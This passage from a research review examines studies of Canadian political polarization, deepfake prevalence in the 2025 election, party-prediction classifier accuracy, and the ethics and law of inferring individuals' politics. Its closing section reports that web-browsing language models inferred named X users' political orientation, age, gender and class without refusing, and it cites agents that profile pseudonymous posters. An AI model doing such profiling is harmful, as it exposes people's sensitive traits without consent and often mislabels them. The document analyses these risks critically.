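In Canada, the correlation had the opposite sign, at +0.74 across 12 provinces and territories, with a much wider interval (0.31 to 0.92). The researchers excluded Nunavut as an outlier because of its tiny population. The correlation appears only in the paper's supplement, while the main text reports that Canada showed no similar pattern.

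The researchers suggest that Canadian vaccine mandates made people resentful but also got them vaccinated. The timing is a problem for this explanation, because they measured polarization in late 2020, before anyone had to show proof of vaccination at a restaurant, although some people may have expected the requirement.

Neither correlation shows that polarized discussion changed anyone's decision about getting vaccinated. In the United States, party could explain the correlation without any effect from Twitter, because Republican states had more polarized vaccine discussions and Republicans trusted the vaccines less. Education also differs between states and affects willingness to get vaccinated. The correlation is between regional averages, so it doesn't show whether the people who took part in polarized discussions were the ones who stayed unvaccinated.

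The Canadian figure has the same weaknesses, and with only 12 points, one or two unusual provinces can change it a lot. Still, if polarized discussion generally put people off vaccines, the correlation in Canada would probably be negative too. Either the Canadian result is due to chance or local conditions matter more than the discussion does. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the causes, but also write that their results suggest polarized discourse contributed to the American differences.

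### Deepfakes in the 2025 election

In its study of the 2025 federal election, the group examined whether the left and right behaved differently online, rather than how much their language differed. Livernoche and colleagues collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April, the week of the vote, and looked for deepfakes, meaning images made with AI.

Their detector flagged 5.9 percent of the images: 7.9 percent on X, 3.3 percent on Reddit and 2.2 percent on Bluesky. In a test on 1,220 images from the same platforms, it caught 77.9 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8 percent of the real images. Correcting for both errors gives a true rate of about 6.6 percent overall, so the researchers' view that they undercounted is reasonable. That view does not hold for Bluesky, because so few images there were fake that false alarms could make up about a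 third of those flagged.

The study also assigned partisanship differently from the COVID-19 work. The earlier classifier was trained on the writing of declared party supporters and had to place every sufficiently active user on the left or the right. The language model used in 2025 could also answer "unknown", and its instructions specified which Canadian parties and leaders belong to each side. The labels describe a general leaning, so someone who attacks the Liberal leader Mark Carney but has never supported the Conservatives might still count as right-leaning.

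Overall, 9.2 percent of images from right-leaning accounts were deepfakes, compared with 3.9 percent from left-leaning ones. Much of this gap comes from the platforms they used:

| Platform | Left: posts | Left: deepfakes | Right: posts | Right: deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 27,306 | 6.5% | 51,764 | 9.7% |
| Bluesky | 36,903 | 2.0% | 3,096 | 1.7% |
| All, including Reddit | 64,271 | 3.9% | 54,901 | 9.2% |

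Overall, right-leaning accounts posted deepfakes more than twice as often as left-leaning ones, but on X alone they did so about one and a half times as often. The overall gap was larger partly because more than half of the left's posts were on Bluesky, where deepfakes were rare for everyone. There was almost no gap on Bluesky, although right-leaning accounts posted only 53 deepfakes there.

A second model sorted the deepfakes by apparent purpose. About half were harmless or non-political, and many of the non-political ones were logo edits or overlays. Defamatory images were much more common on X than on Bluesky.

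Politically harmful deepfakes received only 0.1 percent of the views that the researchers counted on X six months later, and deepfakes of all kinds received 0.5 percent. The accounts that posted the most deepfakes generally had few followers. Realistic fake news imagery was uncommon but got more views than the other political categories. The study did not measure whether anyone believed these images.

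### Twitter users and other Canadians

People who tweet about politics are unusual, so results from Twitter may not apply to other Canadians. Bridgman (2023), in *The Role of Social Media in Polarizing Canadians*, reports that 10 percent of people produced about 80 percent of the Canadian political content on Twitter during the 2019 election. This group had stronger convictions and much more hostility towards the other side than the average Canadian. The COVID-19 study reduces this imbalance by counting each user once, but can't remove it, because people who never tweet about the pandemic are not in the data and the activity classifier skips those who tweet about it only a few times.

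Surveys do find affective polarization among ordinary Canadians, meaning a gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and the other side. In *Polarization and its Discontents* (2019), Owen, Loewen and colleagues asked 1,271 people to rate parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Party supporters gave their own side an average of 67 and the other side 27. Tweet embeddings don't measure this gap directly.

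In the same project, the researchers examined about 50,000 Twitter users who followed more than five election candidates, and found that most of them followed mainly one party's candidates. Even among Green supporters, the least insular group, 70 percent of the candidates they followed were Greens. The researchers assigned each user to the party from which they followed the most candidates, which guarantees some of this result.

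Heavy use of social media was not associated with greater hostility in the survey. The gap in warmth was 34 points among people with high exposure to social media and 39 among those with low exposure. The gap varied far more with strength of partisanship, from 18 points among weak partisans to 55 among very strong ones. Owen and colleagues found no support for the idea that online echo chambers are polarizing Canadians, though people reported their own media use and a single survey can't rule out an effect that builds up over years.

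The political scientist Eric Merkley has found that hostility between Conservative supporters on one side and Liberal and NDP supporters on the other has been growing since the 1980s, long before social media, according to the Centre for Public Ethics' *How Polarized is Canada... And Should We Worry?* In his account, social media mainly amplifies the most extreme voices and gives politicians, journalists and the public a distorted picture of what most people think. Merkley's *Polarization, Eh?* (2026) links the hostility to a widening ideological divide between the two sides. Drawing on survey research, UBC Magazine's *Canada isn’t deeply polarized yet. Here's what new research reveals* describes partisan hostility in Canada as moderate and much less intense than in the US.

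In a short study, a temporary burst can also look like a lasting change. In *Mapping the Winds of Stance Dynamics using Potential Landscape Models*, Steel and Ruths (2026) tracked the views that 4,404 politicians and influencers, nearly all Canadian, expressed online in English and French between January 2022 and June 2026. The average distance from the group's centre grew by only 3 percent. The group became more populist and right-wing overall, though much of that shift may be because most of the posts came from X. The 3 percent figure covers prominent people rather than ordinary users, and it measures the spread of the whole group, so the parties within it could still have moved apart.

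Bridgman accepts that social media has little effect on most people, but he argues that a small polarized minority can do a lot of damage. He points to the 2022 "Freedom Convoy" protests against pandemic rules. Police arrested 47 people for blockading the Ambassador Bridge, which carries about a quarter of the merchandise trade between Canada and the United States. Very active Twitter users may be a suitable sample for studying groups like that, even though they are a poor one for estimating how divided Canadians are.

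## Accuracy for individuals and the ethics of inferring political views

Most accuracy figures for party prediction come from comparing a classifier's predictions with labels based on users' own profiles. In their COVID-19 study, Yang and colleagues also compared their predictions for American users with the party listed in voter registration records. Agreement was much lower, which matters to anyone using such predictions to draw conclusions about a particular person.

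### The check against voter registration

The researchers matched Twitter users with voter records from Ohio, New York, Florida, Arkansas, North Carolina and Washington DC. They combined each person's name and county and converted the result into a fixed string of characters, called a hash. Identical text always produces the same hash, so a Twitter user matched any voter with the same name and county. The researchers dropped users who matched more than one voter.

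About 129,000 of the study's users gave a location in these places, and 32,456 of them matched a voter: 15,272 Democrats, 8,280 Republicans and 8,904 people registered with neither party. After the researchers excluded the people registered with neither party, the profile classifier correctly predicted the registered party for 74.35 percent of users, and the activity classifier, which uses tweets, for 73.35 percent. On the team's own labels, the study reports a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the parties) of 91 percent.

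Nearly two thirds of the matched party members were Democrats. If the people the classifiers scored had the same mix, labelling everyone a Democrat would have been right 65 percent of the time, only about nine points below the classifiers' accuracy. Yang and colleagues consider their result acceptable and in line with similar tests, such as the one in which Barberá's model scored 78 percent.

Some of the matches are probably wrong. A Twitter user who isn't registered in the county may share a name with someone who is, and the comparison then uses a stranger's party. With this mix of voters, a classifier would agree with a random stranger's registration a little over half the time. The activity classifier scored 93 percent on the team's American labels and 73 percent in this comparison. For wrong matches alone to explain the drop, about half of all matches would have to be wrong. That seems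 high, though the paper doesn't estimate how many are.

Registration can also be out of date. Someone who registered as a Democrat in North Carolina in the 1980s may have voted Republican for decades without updating their registration. The researchers add that some users may be independents or third-party supporters, whom a two-party classifier has to assign to one of the major parties. But the researchers had already removed everyone not registered with a major party, so this explanation applies only to people who are registered with one but don't really support it.

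The classifiers also make mistakes. Each of these causes produces the same mismatch, with one party in the voter file and another in the prediction, so the study can't measure how much each contributed.

The profile classifier scored about 97 percent against human readings of American partisans' profiles. It is unlikely that a quarter of self-described partisans belong to the other party, so bad matches and old registrations probably account for much of the gap. The activity classifier also labels people who declare no political affiliation, and its own errors may matter more in those cases.

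Asking people directly would avoid both problems. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 1,384 people who had volunteered their Twitter names in a 2018 survey and reported their political orientation. That sample is too small to track polarization by state and day but large enough to check a classifier.

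### What the errors mean for groups and for individuals

Take 1,000 party members with the same mix as the matched voters, and suppose that the classifier is wrong about 26 percent of each party:

| | Labelled Democrat | Labelled Republican |
|---|---|---|
| 650 registered Democrats | 481 | 169 |
| 350 registered Republicans | 91 | 259 |

Now suppose that 60 percent of the Democrats and 20 percent of the Republicans shared a certain post supporting vaccines. Then 54 percent of the users labelled Democrat and 36 percent of those labelled Republican would have shared it, so a real gap of 40 points would look like 18. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the proportion of wrong labels would stay the same. But researchers who know the error rate for each party can calculate the true averages, provided the errors are unrelated to the behaviour being measured.

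No such correction exists for a named person. Of the 428 people labelled Republican, 169 (39 percent) are registered Democrats, and the label doesn't show which ones. The real error rate is lower than 26 percent if bad matches explain much of that figure, but even at 7 percent, about 70 of the 1,000 people would have the wrong party attached to their names.

Yang and colleagues also compared the balance of left and right users in each region with election results. The correlation was 0.80 in the United States and 0.82 in Canada, which supports using the labels to compare regions. But a classifier that labelled too many people Republican in every region could still produce a high correlation.

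### The team's ethical case

Pelrine and colleagues argue that their work carries little risk compared with its benefits, partly because everyone in their dataset discussed politics publicly, in both tweets and profile, and so would not assume that their affiliation was hidden. That is a fair argument for the Americans in the dataset, but the method is built to classify people who don't declare an affiliation. In the COVID-19 study, the activity classifier labelled about 385,000 users in the American data alone. Someone who tweets about masks knows that the tweets are public, but may not realise that they reveal which party the person supports.

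The researchers also say they used only public data and will never release identifiable information. Withholding that information keeps harassers from using the team's data to find targets, but it doesn't stop other people from running the published code on other accounts.

They also argue that the methods do not allow fine-grained targeting. A party label is indeed little help in choosing a message that would sway someone, but many harmful uses don't require persuasion. An employer screening job applicants or a government looking for opponents needs only the label, and may not care much if a quarter of the labels are wrong.

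Pelrine and colleagues add that foreign governments already try to influence voters, and that advertisers can already target people precisely through the platforms. This is a good reason to think that secrecy would achieve little, but a weaker reason to think that party prediction is harmless. Platform advertising usually lets a campaign reach a category of people without giving it their names, whereas party prediction labels each account.

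The case for publishing is still strong. Label propagation dates from 2002 and RoBERTa is freely available, so anyone with modest programming skills could have built something similar. Withholding the paper would have protected few people and left researchers with little evidence for choosing between methods.

Research on polarization also needs group labels. The other benefits the team lists, such as limiting misinformation and the influence of bots, are less direct because they depend on platforms or governments acting on the findings.

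Aggregate research and individual profiling both start by labelling accounts. A researcher can then calculate one polarization score per province, publish it and delete the labels, whereas someone who profiles individuals keeps the labels and uses them to make decisions about those people.

The voter registration check is harder to classify. The team published only totals, but to get them it had to link Twitter accounts to official records of named people. Hashing gives little protection, because anyone with the voter file can compute the same hashes and recover the names. American campaigns and academics use voter files routinely, and the researchers could get both the files and the Twitter data without asking users. A person may accept that each source is available and still not expect anyone to link the two.

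### Platform, legal and research rules

X prohibits inferring users' political affiliation, except in aggregate analysis without personal data, and it also prohibits "individual profiling". Its rules allow some matching of accounts to public data without the user's consent, and a voter file might qualify. But X also tells developers not to make a link that would surprise the user, and the registration check could well fail that test.

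In its summary for developers, X says only that aggregate research "may be allowed". The rules are part of a contract, and X's *Developer Policy* lets the company cut off anyone who breaks them. The policy also requires developers to delete saved content from accounts that have since gone private or been suspended. A team that followed this rule could not repeat the earlier count of suspended Republicans and Democrats, because that count relied on old profiles. Pelrine and colleagues say they complied with Twitter's terms when they collected their data, and the current wording doesn't show otherwise.

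In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation treats political opinions as a special category of personal data, like health and religion. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveals them unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that people have clearly made public themselves, and another covers scientific research with legal safeguards. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 9 also covers data that reveals a sensitive trait only indirectly.

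A party named in a profile fits the exception for public data well, but a party inferred from retweets does not. A European team would probably have to rely on the research exception. The Montreal team's data on Americans and Canadians largely fall outside the regulation.

Canadian university researchers follow the Panel on Research Ethics' *TCPS 2 (2022)*, a national policy on research involving humans. It exempts a study from ethics board review if the study relies only on information in the public domain and the people concerned have no reasonable expectation of privacy. According to the Panel's *Does Research Using Social Media Platforms Require Research Ethics Board Review?*, a study of public tweets about legalizing marijuana would usually be exempt because Twitter users should not expect privacy.

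The same guidance lists political views as a potentially sensitive topic. It allows researchers to use publicly accessible information only if they meet the platform's terms of use. A Canadian ethics board would therefore have to consider X's ban on inferring affiliation. The team collected its tweets before the guidance appeared in about September 2023, when Kueneman (2023) announced it in *Research Ethics*.

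The rules on joining datasets are stricter. In one of the guidance's examples, a study of political views links posts across platforms by writing style. The study needs review even though all the posts are public, because linking them may identify people. In its chapter on privacy, the Panel on Research Ethics requires approval before any data linkage. If the linkage involves identifiable information, researchers must show that the linkage is essential and that they will keep the data secure.

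Matching Twitter accounts to voter files appears to be linkage of this kind. A board could well approve it without requiring users' consent, since the policy accepts that contacting a very large group may be impracticable. The COVID-19 paper's description of the matching doesn't mention a review, though one may have taken place.

### What language models change

In 2023, Pelrine and colleagues judged that methods needing labelled users, bulk data and some technical skill posed a low risk. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o, given only an instruction, did better than most of the conventional classifiers they had trained for the task. On Debate.org, it reached an F1 of 74 from what users wrote about religion, compared with 75 from their political texts. Its F1 was about 70 for science and health, and lower for sport, music and fashion.

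Accuracy stayed high when the researchers used a stricter filter to remove texts with possible political content. Some useful clues were cultural references, such as Taylor Swift or Tesla. Avoiding political arguments therefore only partly protects people from having their views inferred, although scores around 70 still mean that many individuals are misclassified.

Alizadeh and colleagues gave language models with web access only an X username and asked for the person's age, gender, socioeconomic status and political orientation. GPT-4o, o3 and a web-browsing version of Llama looked up the accounts and never refused. The researchers describe the accuracy as moderate to high.

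They also created 48 accounts for invented people, but X suspended 21 of them. For the other 27, the models relied partly on names and profile pictures, which introduced gender and political biases. These biases largely disappeared among the more active users in the survey sample. People who post very little may therefore get a political label based on their name or face.

Other researchers have defended publishing this kind of work much as Rabbany's team has. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes how AI agents can profile people who post under pseudonyms. It argues that withholding the research would not remove the risk and would leave defenders knowing less than attackers. It also proposes ways to reduce the threat.

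The argument that publishing party prediction methods adds little risk is stronger now than in 2023, because people can ask a language model to guess a stranger's politics. The reassurance about fine-grained targeting is less convincing now, because one model can infer party, age, gender and social class, which together are a reasonable start for a tailored message.

Alizadeh and colleagues recommend that AI companies restrict this ability in their public products but keep controlled access for verified researchers. The restriction would make casual profiling harder, but it would not stop people who run open models, such as the Llama version in the study, on their own computers. Companies may already have changed how their models respond since these tests.
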